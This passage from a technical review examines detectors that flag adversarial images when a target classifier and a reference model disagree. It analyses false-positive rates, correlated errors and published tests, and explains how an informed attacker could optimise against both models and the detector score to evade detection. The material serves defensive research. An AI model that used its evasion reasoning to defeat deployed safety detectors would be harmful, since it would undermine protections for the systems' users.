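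Some earlier detectors compared several versions of a single network, made, for example, by randomly switching off some of its units. Monteiro and colleagues argued that such versions share most of their structure, so a gradient-based attack on one affects the others similarly. They therefore wanted two classifiers with similar accuracy but very different structures.

The two networks trained on MNIST were a small convolutional network, which slides filters across the image, and a fully connected network, which gives every pixel its own weights. They labelled 97.6% and 96.6% of the test digits correctly. The two trained on CIFAR-10 were VGG16 and ResNet50, standard convolutional networks of different designs, which reached 92.5% and 92.0% accuracy.

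The researchers trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, to distinguish clean images from attacks using both networks' outputs. Each network outputs ten class probabilities, so the SVM received 20 numbers per image. Its boundary could be curved, so it could learn more complicated rules than a fixed threshold on the distance between the two outputs.

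Training the two networks requires only images and labels, but training the SVM also requires examples of attacks. For each of seven ways of altering images, the researchers drew 10,000 images from the networks' training data and left about half of them unaltered. For each remaining image, they chose one of the two networks at random and increased the distortion until that network misclassified it. Each attack therefore used full knowledge of one network and none of the other, and no attack targeted the SVM.

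Four of the methods use gradients. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, and IGSM repeats this in small steps. JSMA changes the pixels that most affect the output. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as linear and moves the image towards it by the shortest path. The other three are blur, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

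Monteiro and colleagues report detection rates and overall accuracy, but not false positive rates. About half of the examples were attacks, so the accuracy is roughly the average of the share of attacks detected and the share of clean images accepted. The false positive rates below are estimated from that relation and could be off by one or two percentage points because of rounding.

| Attack | Detected, MNIST | Implied false positives, MNIST | Detected, CIFAR-10 | Implied false positives, CIFAR-10 |
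|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93% | 7% | 93% | 7% |
| IGSM | 92% | 10% | 94% | 8% |
| JSMA | 93% | 9% | 97% | 11% |
| DeepFool | 91% | 7% | 91% | 9% |

With a 91% detection rate, a 9% false positive rate and one attack per 1,000 inputs, only about 1% of alarms would be correct. The false positive rate would probably be higher on new images, because networks make fewer mistakes on the images used to train them.

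The paper compares these detection rates with published results for two other detectors. On CIFAR-10, the two-model detector caught 91% of DeepFool attacks, against 77% for feature squeezing and 43% for the five-network ensemble of Bagnall and colleagues. On MNIST, feature squeezing did better, catching 98% to 100% of the attacks from the other three gradient methods. The networks and attack settings differed, and both other detectors had false positive rates of about 5% or less, so the comparison does not show which detector has the lowest bypass rate.

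The researchers' attacks were probably easier to detect because they stopped at the first mistake, which leaves the attacked network almost undecided between two classes. Most networks are confident about the images they were trained on, so the SVM could have detected many attacks from one network's low confidence, without using the other network. Monteiro and colleagues report no test with a single network's output, so the contribution of the second network is unknown. An attacker could also remove this clue by continuing until the target was confident in the wrong label.

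The detection rates also do not directly measure 1 − *q*, the share of attacks on the target that raise an alarm. Because the researchers chose the attacked network at random, about half the attacks were aimed at the network that a deployed system would use as its reference. Many of these would have left the target's label correct.

### Attacks the detector had not seen

Monteiro and colleagues trained the SVM on one kind of alteration and tested it on the others. The table gives the range of its accuracy on gradient attacks that were not in its training data. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

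| Alteration used to train the SVM | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78–90% | 89–93% |
| IGSM | 87–92% | 91–92% |
| JSMA | 91% | 90–92% |
| DeepFool | 89–91% | 92% |
| Gaussian blur | 54–66% | 67–80% |
| Gaussian noise | 62–89% | 77–85% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 76–91% | 72–80% |

An SVM trained on one gradient attack usually recognised the others, especially on CIFAR-10, but one trained on blurred digits did little better than guessing on MNIST. Because the SVM has to be trained on attack examples, the paper's claim that the method needs no prior knowledge of how attackers make adversarial inputs is true only of the two networks. A defender who used the plain disagreement rule would need no attack examples.

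All of these attacks, familiar or not, targeted only one network. An informed attacker could target both, because the SVM's score changes smoothly with the 20 probabilities and its gradient can be followed back through both networks to the pixels. The experiments show that separate training often prevents an attack on one network from fooling the other when the attacker makes the smallest change that works, but they provide no evidence that the pair resists attacks designed to fool both.

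### False alarms from ordinary mistakes

The number of false alarms depends mainly on how accurate the networks are, because two separately trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues tested shared an architecture and had fitted their training images almost perfectly. The error rate was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate for networks trained on separate halves of the data, and 1 to 1.3 times for networks trained on the same images with different starting weights or a different image order.

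The next table applies these ratios to targets with 5% and 20% error, assuming the reference is equally accurate. The last row shows the case where the networks make mistakes independently and each of the nine wrong labels in a ten-class task is equally likely.

| Assumption | False positives at 5% error | False positives at 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images | 3.8–5% | 15–20% |
| Separate training images | 5–5.6% | 20–22% |
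| Any possible pair | 0–10% | 0–40% |
| Independent mistakes | 9.7% | 35.6% |

On a million clean images, a pair of networks trained on the same data would therefore raise about 38,000 to 50,000 false alarms at 5% error, and about 154,000 to 200,000 at 20%. If one input in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught every attack, 2% to 2.6% of alarms would be correct at 5% error, and about 0.5% to 0.6% at 20%.

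These ratios don't hold for every pair of networks, and they would predict too many false alarms for the ImageNet networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. The share of images on which two networks disagree must also be at least the difference between their accuracies.

Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on unfamiliar kinds of pictures from PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement stayed close to error in most cases. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Where the relation holds, each extra mistake on unfamiliar pictures gives a detector roughly one extra false positive. If a new camera raised the target's error from 5% to 20%, the false positive rate would also rise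 by about 15 percentage points.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, criticised the calibration argument that Jiang and colleagues gave for this relation. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, even within the ordinary test set. Calibration was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Checking calibration also requires correct labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly.

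This criticism matters less to someone building a detector, who wants to know the disagreement rate itself. They can measure it by counting disagreements on unlabelled clean images, without estimating the error or assuming good calibration. The relation is mainly useful before training the reference, for estimating how many false alarms to expect.

### How a probability threshold changes the rate

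Raising the probability threshold τ lowers the false positive rate but lets more attacks through. The invented two-class examples below show which inputs changing the threshold affects. The first class is correct in each example.

| Input | Target | Reference | L1 distance | Label rule | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, both models undecided | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.10 | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
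| Clean, reference less certain | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.70 | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Clean, reference confidently wrong | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.95) | 1.80 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Attack that stops at the first mistake | (0.49, 0.51) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.92 | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Attack that continues | (0.05, 0.95) | (0.95, 0.05) | 1.80 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Even a low threshold removes the label rule's false alarms where both models are undecided, but it adds false alarms where the models agree on the label with different confidence. Raising τ to 1.5 removes both kinds and leaves only confident disagreements, but the detector then misses the attack that stops at the first mistake. An uninformed attacker who makes the smallest change that works can therefore evade a strict threshold by accident.

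A target with 20% error makes this trade-off much harder. To reduce the false positive rate from 15–20% to 1%, the defender has to set τ above the scores of 99% of clean images. Jiang and colleagues note that individual neural networks are usually overconfident, so many clean disagreements will have scores near the maximum of 2. The threshold then also has to be near 2, and the detector catches only attacks that make the target confidently wrong while leaving the reference confidently right. With 5% error, there are fewer confident disagreements to exclude, so τ can be lower.

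*VoteAlign* notes that when a clean image scores higher than an attack, no threshold on a detector's score can accept the image and flag the attack. Its detector uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, with three small added networks called heads that score the image for signs of an attack. The researchers trained the heads separately on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. The detector adds a second test to the threshold, raising an alarm only if the average score exceeds the threshold and a separately fitted SVM also classifies the image as an attack.

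Over ten complete refits, the SVM test removed 62% of the false alarms that the average score alone would have raised. The average number of missed attacks rose from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066. In the main test, the detector flagged 27 of 100,000 clean ImageNet images and caught 99.97% of successful attacks made with a 40-step gradient method. If one in every 1,000 inputs were an attack, about 79% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

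These heads detect signs of an attack and don't label the object, so the result is not directly comparable with results from a target and reference classifier. The attacks were also aimed only at the CLIP classifier. Although the heads were trained separately, they and the SVM all use the internal features that CLIP computes for the classifier. If an attacker altered an image so that those features resembled the features of a clean image from another class, it would probably fool both the classifier and every part of the detector.

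### Agreement between ordinary and adversarially trained models

Separate networks can also differ in the images they learn from. In *AlignFix*, Nirala, Tian and colleagues (2025) combine an ordinarily trained classifier with an adversarially trained one, which has learned to correctly label images altered by attacks. They report that the two kinds of model rely on distinct sets of features and that each remains fairly accurate on attacks built using the other.

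AlignFix changes the input slightly towards the class that the ordinary model predicts, using a loss that includes both models, and then compares their labels. If the models agree, the system accepts that prediction. If they still disagree, it returns the adversarially trained model's answer to the original input.

The first step moves the input towards the class that the ordinary model predicts. It relies on an observation that the two models agree more often when the input moves towards its correct class. On a clean image, the ordinary model is usually right, so the change should help the adversarially trained model reach the same answer. On an attacked image, the ordinary model may be wrong, and the method works if the change doesn't make the adversarially trained model predict the same wrong class.

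This step helps with clean images, on which adversarially trained models are often less accurate than ordinary ones. If the ordinary model were right on 95% of them and the adversarially trained model on 85%, for example, the two would disagree on at least 10%, and a simple disagreement rule would flag all of those. AlignFix can bring some of these pairs of predictions into agreement before it compares them. If they still disagree, it returns an answer without flagging the image, so disagreement on a clean image causes an error only if that answer is wrong.

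Nirala and colleagues tested the defence on two families of image network, ResNets and vision transformers, using the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet. They describe it as highly effective against black-box attackers, who cannot see the models' weights or gradients. Some of these attackers repeatedly change an image and watch the system's output scores, some see only its labels, and others build the attack on a different model and rely on it transferring to the target.

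These tests cover a wider range of attackers than those of Monteiro and colleagues, because an attacker who queries the whole system responds to both models, if only through the system's output. But success against black-box attackers does not show that the defence would withstand an informed attacker, who can also calculate how the first step will change the image and follow the gradients of both models through it.

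### Does separate training make errors independent?

The argument for separate training often rests on a calculation. Suppose an attack on the target has a 10% chance of also fooling a separately trained reference. If a second reference fails independently at the same rate, the chance of fooling both is 1%, and a third reduces it to 0.1%. Xu and colleagues put the idea behind such detectors more cautiously: "one adversarial example may not fool every DNN [deep neural network] model". That is true, but it doesn't justify multiplying the probabilities.

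Two networks make independent errors only if knowing that one is wrong about an input does not change the chance that the other is wrong too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the effect of departures from independence. If the networks have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and φ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of inputs both get wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + φ · √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

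If two networks have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are statistically independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of inputs. With the same error rates, that share can be as high as 5%, ten times as large, if the weaker network makes every mistake the stronger one makes.

The disagreement rates that Jiang and colleagues measured rule out independence on clean images. Let both networks have error rate *e*, let *w* be the share of images that both get wrong, and let *d* be their disagreement rate. Exactly one network is wrong on a share 2(*e* − *w*) of the images, and the two must disagree on all of these. So *d* ≥ 2(*e* − *w*), which gives *w* ≥ *e* − *d*/2. If *d* is about equal to *e*, at least about half of each network's errors are on images that the other also gets wrong.

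For two networks with 5% error, that means both are wrong on at least 2.5% of images, ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation φ between their errors is at least 0.47. At 20% error, both are wrong on at least 10% of images, compared with 4% under independence, and φ is at least 0.375.

On some of these shared errors, the two networks also give the same wrong label, so they raise no alarm. The figures from Bhojanapalli and colleagues imply that two of their networks gave the same wrong label on about 2.8% of CIFAR-10 images. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, the share would be 0.04%. On ImageNet, the implied share is about 13% of images, which is more than half of each network's errors.

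Training the networks on different images makes them disagree only slightly more often. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each. Pairs trained on the same images from different starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of test images. Pairs that also had different training images disagreed on 34.8%. The error was 33.7% for the first group and almost the same for the second. If the networks made mistakes independently at this rate, they would disagree on about 55% of test images. Networks trained on different images of the same kind, labelled in the same way, evidently still make many of the same mistakes.

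Using different architectures may make the two networks' errors even less correlated, but evidence from language models suggests that the benefit is limited. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 language models from five families on whether they accepted false claims, using a linear classifier called a probe to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit of lower correlation could be cancelled if the second model was less accurate.

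Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, while random choices would match 13% of the time. On a second set, the average was 60%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so improving both models in a pair can reduce false alarms but make the remaining errors harder to detect.

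*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Disagreement would still have been a useful warning, because at least one model was correct on 98.4% of questions, which means some other model gave a different answer for at least 83% of the best model's mistakes. But a warning triggered by any disagreement among the 15 models would also go off whenever a single weak model made a mistake.

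All these figures concern ordinary errors, and attacks could behave differently. Ordinary errors often come from blurred, unusual or wrongly labelled inputs that would confuse any classifier, whereas an attack exploits how a particular network responds to small changes. Separately trained networks may therefore differ more on attacks than on ordinary errors. However, networks can learn faint patterns that predict the labels well but people do not notice. Two networks trained on the same data are likely to learn some of the same patterns, and an attack that alters those patterns can fool both.

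*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma et al., 2023) shows that attackers can increase this overlap. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the network used to build attacks to match the predictions of another, independently trained network. On ImageNet, attacks built on the tuned network transferred to other models significantly better than attacks built on the original. So separate training does leave some weaknesses specific to one network, or the tuning would have helped little. But an attacker who has never seen the reference can train a stand-in so that attacks built on it rely less on those weaknesses and more on shared ones.

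Even perfectly independent failures would not protect against an attacker who can search. Suppose that 30% of the changes allowed by the budget fool the target and 30% independently fool the reference. Then 9% fool both, and in a ten-class task where the wrong labels are also random, 1% make both models give the same wrong label. An informed attacker who tries changes at random has a 95% chance of finding one within 300 attempts, and one who follows the gradients of both models will usually need far fewer. A reference trained in a deliberately different way, as in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, may make such changes rarer, but the attacker needs to find only one.

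## Separate references built to rely on different features

A reference with new random weights, or even a new architecture, can still learn the same faint patterns as the target. Some designers therefore keep the training separate but change what the reference learns from, so that an attack on the target's features is less likely to affect the reference. In the linear example, a reference that used separate inputs blocked transfer completely but did not stop an attacker who aimed at both models. Detectors that apply this idea to real networks also do well against uninformed attackers. It is harder to tell how well they resist informed attackers, because most published attacks were not designed to make the two models agree.

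### A reference trained to compare images

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, by George Adam and colleagues, uses a triplet network as the reference. The network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each training step uses three images: an anchor, another image of the same class and an image of a different class. If *d*₊ is the distance from the anchor's embedding to the same-class image and *d*₋ the distance to the other image, the loss is

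max(0, α + *d*₊ − *d*₋).

The loss reaches zero once the other-class image is farther away than the same-class image by at least the margin α. With α = 0.5, a same-class distance of 0.3 and an other-class distance of 0.6 give a loss of 0.2, so training pulls the same-class image closer and pushes the other one away. The target is LeNet, a small convolutional network with a softmax output. Both models learn to recognise MNIST digits, and neither receives any signal from the other.

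A triplet network doesn't output class probabilities, so Adam and colleagues derive them from image similarities. They draw 50 training images of each class at random, average the new image's similarity to each group, and put the ten averages through a softmax. The detector then compares the two models' probabilities for the target's top class and raises an alarm if they differ by 0.4 or more.

This rule can miss an image that the target and the reference label differently. Suppose the target gives "3" a probability of 0.50, while the reference gives "3" only 0.15 and "8" 0.60. The difference for "3" is 0.35, which is too small to raise an alarm. An attack that stops at the target's decision boundary leaves the target's top probability at 0.5 or less, so the detector catches it only if the reference gives that class almost no probability.

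The two models gave the same label to 91.1% of clean digits, so the label rule would flag the other 8.9%. The 0.4 threshold flagged between 9.1% and 9.7%. These rates are high for MNIST. LeNet was right on 99.0% of clean images, and two networks that accurate can disagree on at most 2%. The researchers say the level of agreement means false positives are not a major concern, but if one input in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught 95% of attacks, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

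Nearly all of these false alarms come from the reference's mistakes. Both models were right on 90.8% of images, so the triplet network's accuracy was about 91%. That is slightly below the 92.1% that Adam and colleagues report for logistic regression, a linear classifier. A better-trained triplet network might agree with LeNet much more often, so the experiment does not show how many false alarms similarity training itself causes.

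The researchers then attacked LeNet alone and checked whether the triplet network made the same mistake. Besides FGSM and IGSM, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small L2 change that causes an error. Judging by their counts, the percentages are of about 10,000 images. The last column is the number of matching mistakes divided by the number of attacks that fooled LeNet, which is *q* under the label rule.

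| Attack on LeNet | Fooled LeNet | Fooled the triplet network | Same wrong label | Estimated *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.9% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 8% |
| IGSM | 13.0% | 9.4% | 0.7% | 5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.0% | 12.1% | 4.9% | 5% |

FGSM and IGSM rarely fooled even the undefended LeNet, so the last row is the most informative. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks seven times as dangerous as these two when measured as a share of all altered images, but most of that difference disappears when failed attacks are excluded.

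The triplet network's error rates in this table are close to its 9% error on clean digits. If the counts include digits it already got wrong, few of the attacks transferred. Attacks built on the triplet network transferred even less to LeNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the triplet network on 81.9% of images but LeNet on only 1.3%, and the two networks gave the same wrong label on 0.8%.

When both models were wrong, though, they agreed more often than chance predicts. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled LeNet on nearly every image, so almost all of the 12.1% that the triplet network got wrong were shared errors. About 40% of those had the same wrong label, compared with the 11% expected if labels were chosen at random among the nine wrong digits. Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found a stronger effect on ImageNet. Pairs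 of models gave the same wrong label to 12% to 40% of the images that fooled both, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance with 999 wrong labels available.

Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, also found that attacks tend to cause the same mistake in different models. They attribute this to faint predictive patterns that people do not notice. Changing such a pattern pushes two models towards the same wrong class if both use it in the same way. Models that use it differently make different mistakes, even when the models are similar and whatever the size of the change. A reference can therefore share some of the target's patterns and still raise an alarm, provided it associates them with different classes.

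Adam and colleagues also found that attacks transferred much more often between models with similar gradients. They inserted variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress a signal and rebuild it, at up to three points in LeNet to remove the attacker's noise. They built attacks against the version with all three VAEs and tested them on versions with one or two. The Carlini–Wagner attack transferred on at most 0.3% of images when the cosine between the two versions' gradients was 0.19 to 0.25, and on 78% to 96% when it was 0.65 to 0.77. The versions fell into these two groups according to whether they had a VAE at the input, so the results give little evidence about cosines in between.

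The researchers suggest going further and training a second LeNet to give the same predictions as the first but with perpendicular gradients, which would require a loss that depends on both models. This training might keep false alarms low while stopping attacks from transferring between the models. In the linear case, however, perpendicular weights increase the smallest change an informed attacker needs by only 41%.

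### Shuffled images and restrained parameters

A designer can also keep the ordinary softmax loss and change the reference's input. In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, Alam and colleagues (2022) cut each image into blocks, rearrange them in a fixed order, and train the reference on the result. They call this method split-and-shuffle. The target still receives the normal image.

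Shuffling matters only because the networks are convolutional. A fully connected network could learn the same function from shuffled images by shuffling its weights to match. A convolutional network's filters cover neighbouring pixels, and the shuffle gives some pixels new neighbours. The shuffle also breaks up any shape larger than a block, so the reference can't recognise a truck by its outline in the usual way.

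However, small patterns survive. If the blocks are 8 by 8 pixels and the first filters cover 3 by 3 pixels, a filter can be centred on any of the 64 pixels in a block, and 36 of those positions keep it entirely inside the block. The filter therefore receives the same pixels as before at more than half the positions. If the target's weaknesses lie in fine texture rather than large shapes, the reference may learn many of the same weaknesses.

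The shuffle also doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the order. It moves pixel values without changing them, so an alteration has the same L2 and L∞ size before and after shuffling. The attacker can calculate the reference's gradient on the shuffled image, move the gradient's blocks back to their original places and add the result to the target's gradient.

In the paper's other method, Alam and colleagues identify the parameters that matter most to the target's predictions and restrain those parameters in the reference, which must then classify the image in other ways. The two models are trained separately, but the reference depends on the target, and this dependence is meant to make the models differ.

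How well this restraint works probably depends on the reference's starting weights. The units in a layer have no natural order, so two networks can compute the same function while storing the same features in different units. A reference that starts from random weights could therefore relearn a restrained feature in other units. If it starts from the target's weights, the feature is already in the restrained units, so the restraint is more likely to remove it.

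Both methods make the reference less accurate, which causes more false alarms. Alam and colleagues count an attack as successful only when both models give the same wrong label, which is the right measure for the label rule.

### Comparing boxes with outlines

Giving the reference a different task is another way to change what it learns. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for automated driving that compares the outputs of two models on the same street scene. An object detection model draws a labelled box around each object. An instance segmentation model marks each object's pixels, which also determine a box.

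Two findings match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough, for example if the shared area is at least half of the total area the boxes cover. The detector calculates the share of each model's findings that have a match, and the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two shares. If one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and six match, the shares are 0.60 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. The detector raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

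The researchers paired six object detection models with five segmentation models, all tuned on BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes. They attacked one model at a time on 1,000 images, with 40 gradient steps and an L∞ budget of 16/255. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. All 30 pairs scored above 0.85, and most scored above 0.95.

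In the best pairs, which had an AUC of 0.999, both models came from the same family of designs and used a ResNet as their backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. Attacks transferred easily between them. One attack lowered an object detection model's accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18 and also lowered the score of a segmentation model with the same type of backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. It lowered the score of a segmentation model with a different backbone only from 21.0 to 9.4.

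The detector caught these transferred attacks because the two models made different errors. In Chen and colleagues' example, the attacked model predicted far more nonexistent objects than its partner, especially riders and motorcycles. Two fooled image classifiers can easily agree because each gives only one label, but two fooled models that describe a whole scene would agree only if they predicted the same nonexistent objects in the same places.

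The similar pairs were also generally the most consistent on clean images. So for this kind of output, making the reference more like the target helped with both false alarms and uninformed attackers. The models shared a design but not weights, so the experiment did not test what would happen if one backbone served both tasks.

The consistency score averages over all the objects in the scene, so even an uninformed attacker could hide a single pedestrian without lowering it much. Suppose both models find *n* objects and an attack removes one from the object detection model's output without changing anything else. The score falls from 1 to 2(*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1), which is 0.80 for three objects and 0.95 for ten. Chen and colleagues warn that a threshold of 0.75 would already cause false positives, yet even that threshold would miss the attack whenever *n* is three or more.

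In a road test, the detector flagged a printed stop sign designed to fool the object detection model. That model missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, while the segmentation model still detected it. A missing sign lowers the score a lot when little else is in view. On a busy street, a detector would need to check each unmatched object separately, and ordinary model errors would then cause more false alarms.

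### Attacking two losses and attacking agreement

An informed attacker has to make the target misclassify an input without triggering the detector. Many tests substitute the simpler goal of raising both models' losses. The two goals can conflict, as in this invented example of two altered pictures of a cat. Probabilities are listed in the order cat, truck, ship.

| Altered image | Target | Reference | Sum of losses for "cat" | Sum of losses for "truck" | L1 distance |
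|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 9.2 | 4.6 | 1.94 |
| B | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

An attacker who tries to make both models as wrong as possible about the cat will choose image A, which any disagreement rule would flag. Image B would fool the target without being flagged. To avoid choosing image A, the attacker can pick a wrong class, here "truck", and lower both models' losses for that class, which favours image B. The attacker can also add the detector's score to the objective.

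The published tests of the three designs differ on exactly this point.

| Test | What the attack tried to change | Did it optimise the detector's own score? |
|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues, informed attack | The two models' separate losses | No |
| Chen and colleagues, joint attack | The sum of the two models' losses | No |
| Chen and colleagues, adaptive attack | Both losses and the similarity of unfiltered outputs | Only a substitute for it |
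| Adam and colleagues, joint attack | The target's label and the detector's output | Yes |

Alam and colleagues' attack takes one step on each model's loss and does not push the models towards the same label, but they count it as successful only when both models give the same wrong label. If the two models chose their wrong labels at random in a ten-class task, eight out of nine images that fooled both would count as failures. A single step is also a weak attack. In Adam and colleagues' tests, the single-step attack FGSM fooled LeNet on 8.9% of images, while the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it on 99.0%. A low success rate would therefore be poor evidence that the pair is hard to fool jointly.

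The paper's figures for the size of change needed don't settle the matter either. Some of its L2 sizes for MNIST reach 54, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, two images can be at most √784 = 28 apart. The larger figures may be running totals over successive changes, which can be much larger than the distance from the original image to the final one.

Chen and colleagues ran their joint attack on one pair of driving models and report how it affected accuracy and consistency.

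| Images | Consistency | Object detection accuracy | Segmentation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.91 | 29.8 | 19.8 |
| Attack on object detection | 0.10 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Attack on segmentation | 0.06 | 18.2 | 0.01 |
| Joint attack | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.52 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The joint attack ruined both outputs and produced higher consistency than the single-model attacks, even though it was not designed to make the outputs agree. Consistency was still far lower than for clean images, so the detector caught the attack easily.

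When Chen and colleagues allowed the joint attack a larger budget, the detector caught it more easily. This is a clear sign that the attack had the wrong goal. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so an attacker trying to avoid detection can't do worse with it. Here the attack used the larger budget to make both models more wrong, and they became wrong in more varied ways.

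The adaptive attack adds a term for agreement:

β · *L*con + (1 − β) · (*L*det + *L*seg).

*L*det and *L*seg are the two models' losses, and *L*con is the cosine similarity between the two sets of proposed objects. The AUC fell to 0.95 when β was 0.995, which put nearly all the weight on agreement. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detector is still effective but note that the attack's loss could be improved.

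A detector with an AUC of 0.95 may still miss many attacks when its false positive rate is kept low. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed two normal curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 75% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate and 50% at a 1% rate. With an AUC of 0.999, it would catch about 98% at the 1% rate. Real scores may not follow such curves, but the example shows how much a small drop in AUC can matter when attacks are rare and the defender needs few false alarms.

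The agreement term is also only loosely related to the detector's score. It compares proposals before the models discard overlapping boxes, whereas the detector counts matches among the boxes that remain. Two models could agree on many proposals that they later discard and differ on the few that they keep. In a closer test, the attacker would choose a false scene, such as the real one without a particular pedestrian, and push both models towards it. The other objects would still match, which would help the attacker. The accuracy figures also show that the pair in this test has different backbones, so the experiment does not test how well the best pairs would resist the attack.

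An attack with the right loss terms can still fail, because optimizing their weighted sum often favors one goal too heavily at the expense of the other, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) found in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

Of these tests, only Adam and colleagues' includes the detector's output in the attack. They treat "adversarial" as an eleventh class beside the ten digits. If *Z* is the target's largest raw score and *D* is the detector's score, with positive values meaning an alarm, the new class gets the score (*D* + 1) · *Z*. When *Z* is 8, for example, a *D* of 0.5 gives the new class a score of 12, higher than any digit's, while a *D* of −0.5 gives it 4, lower than the top digit's. An attack that makes this combined classifier choose a wrong digit has therefore both fooled the target and avoided the alarm.

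Against the plain LeNet, the Carlini–Wagner version of this attack fooled the target on 78.7% of images, compared with 99.0% when the attack ignored the detector. The researchers think the rate probably fell because the combined model gives a weaker gradient signal. If so, a better search might have fooled both the target and the detector more often. The detector flagged 84.8% of the altered images, so at most 15.2% fooled both. That is up to 19% of the attacks that fooled the target, compared with about 5% when the attack ignored the detector.

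The paper's headline claim is that, for the LeNet with VAEs that switch on and off at random, fewer than 7% of the altered images fooled both the target and the detector. This figure comes from subtracting the detector's accuracy of 63.5% from the attack's success rate of 70.2%. The subtraction gives the smallest share of images that could have fooled both, so the actual share may be higher. The 63.5% also comes from a different version of the target, in which the VAEs are always on.

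For the randomly switching version, the detector flagged 65.7% of the altered images and missed 34.3%. If the detection rate and the attack's success rate refer to the same images, between 4.5% and 34.3% of them fooled both the target and the detector. If the detection rate refers only to images that fooled the target, the share is about 24%. At 34.3%, nearly half of the successful attacks would go unnoticed, and the false positive rate is already about 9%.

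In Adam and colleagues' tests of the VAEs without the detector, Carlini–Wagner attacks built on the undefended LeNet fooled the randomly switching version on only 14.0% of images, but attacking that version directly raised the rate to 98.4%. They explain that an iterative attack meets different arrangements of the VAEs at different steps and, by working on each in turn, can eventually fool all of them, even if their gradients are perpendicular. They expect a network with 25 or more layers to have too many arrangements for this to be practical, but a detector with one target and one reference gives the attacker only two models to alternate between.

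## References trained together with the target or with each other

Training two models with a shared loss lets the defender directly control how similar they become. Rewarding agreement should reduce false alarms, and penalising it should expose more attacks. Joint training did both in one text detector, where the references agreed more often on clean inputs and less often on attacks than separately trained references did.

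### One update of mutual learning

Mutual learning, the method of Zhang and colleagues, is joint output matching in its plainest form, with a separate loss for each network. If *t* and *r* are the class probabilities of the target and the reference, the losses are

target: CE(target) + KL(*r* ‖ *t*)

reference: CE(reference) + KL(*t* ‖ *r*).

Training repeats four steps for each small batch of images:

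1. Both networks compute their probabilities.
2. The target's weights move a small step that lowers its loss, while *r* stays fixed.
3. The target computes its probabilities again.
4. The reference's weights move a small step that lowers its loss, while the new *t* stays fixed.

The paper's algorithm prints a plus sign in front of the gradient, but a step that lowers the loss needs a minus.

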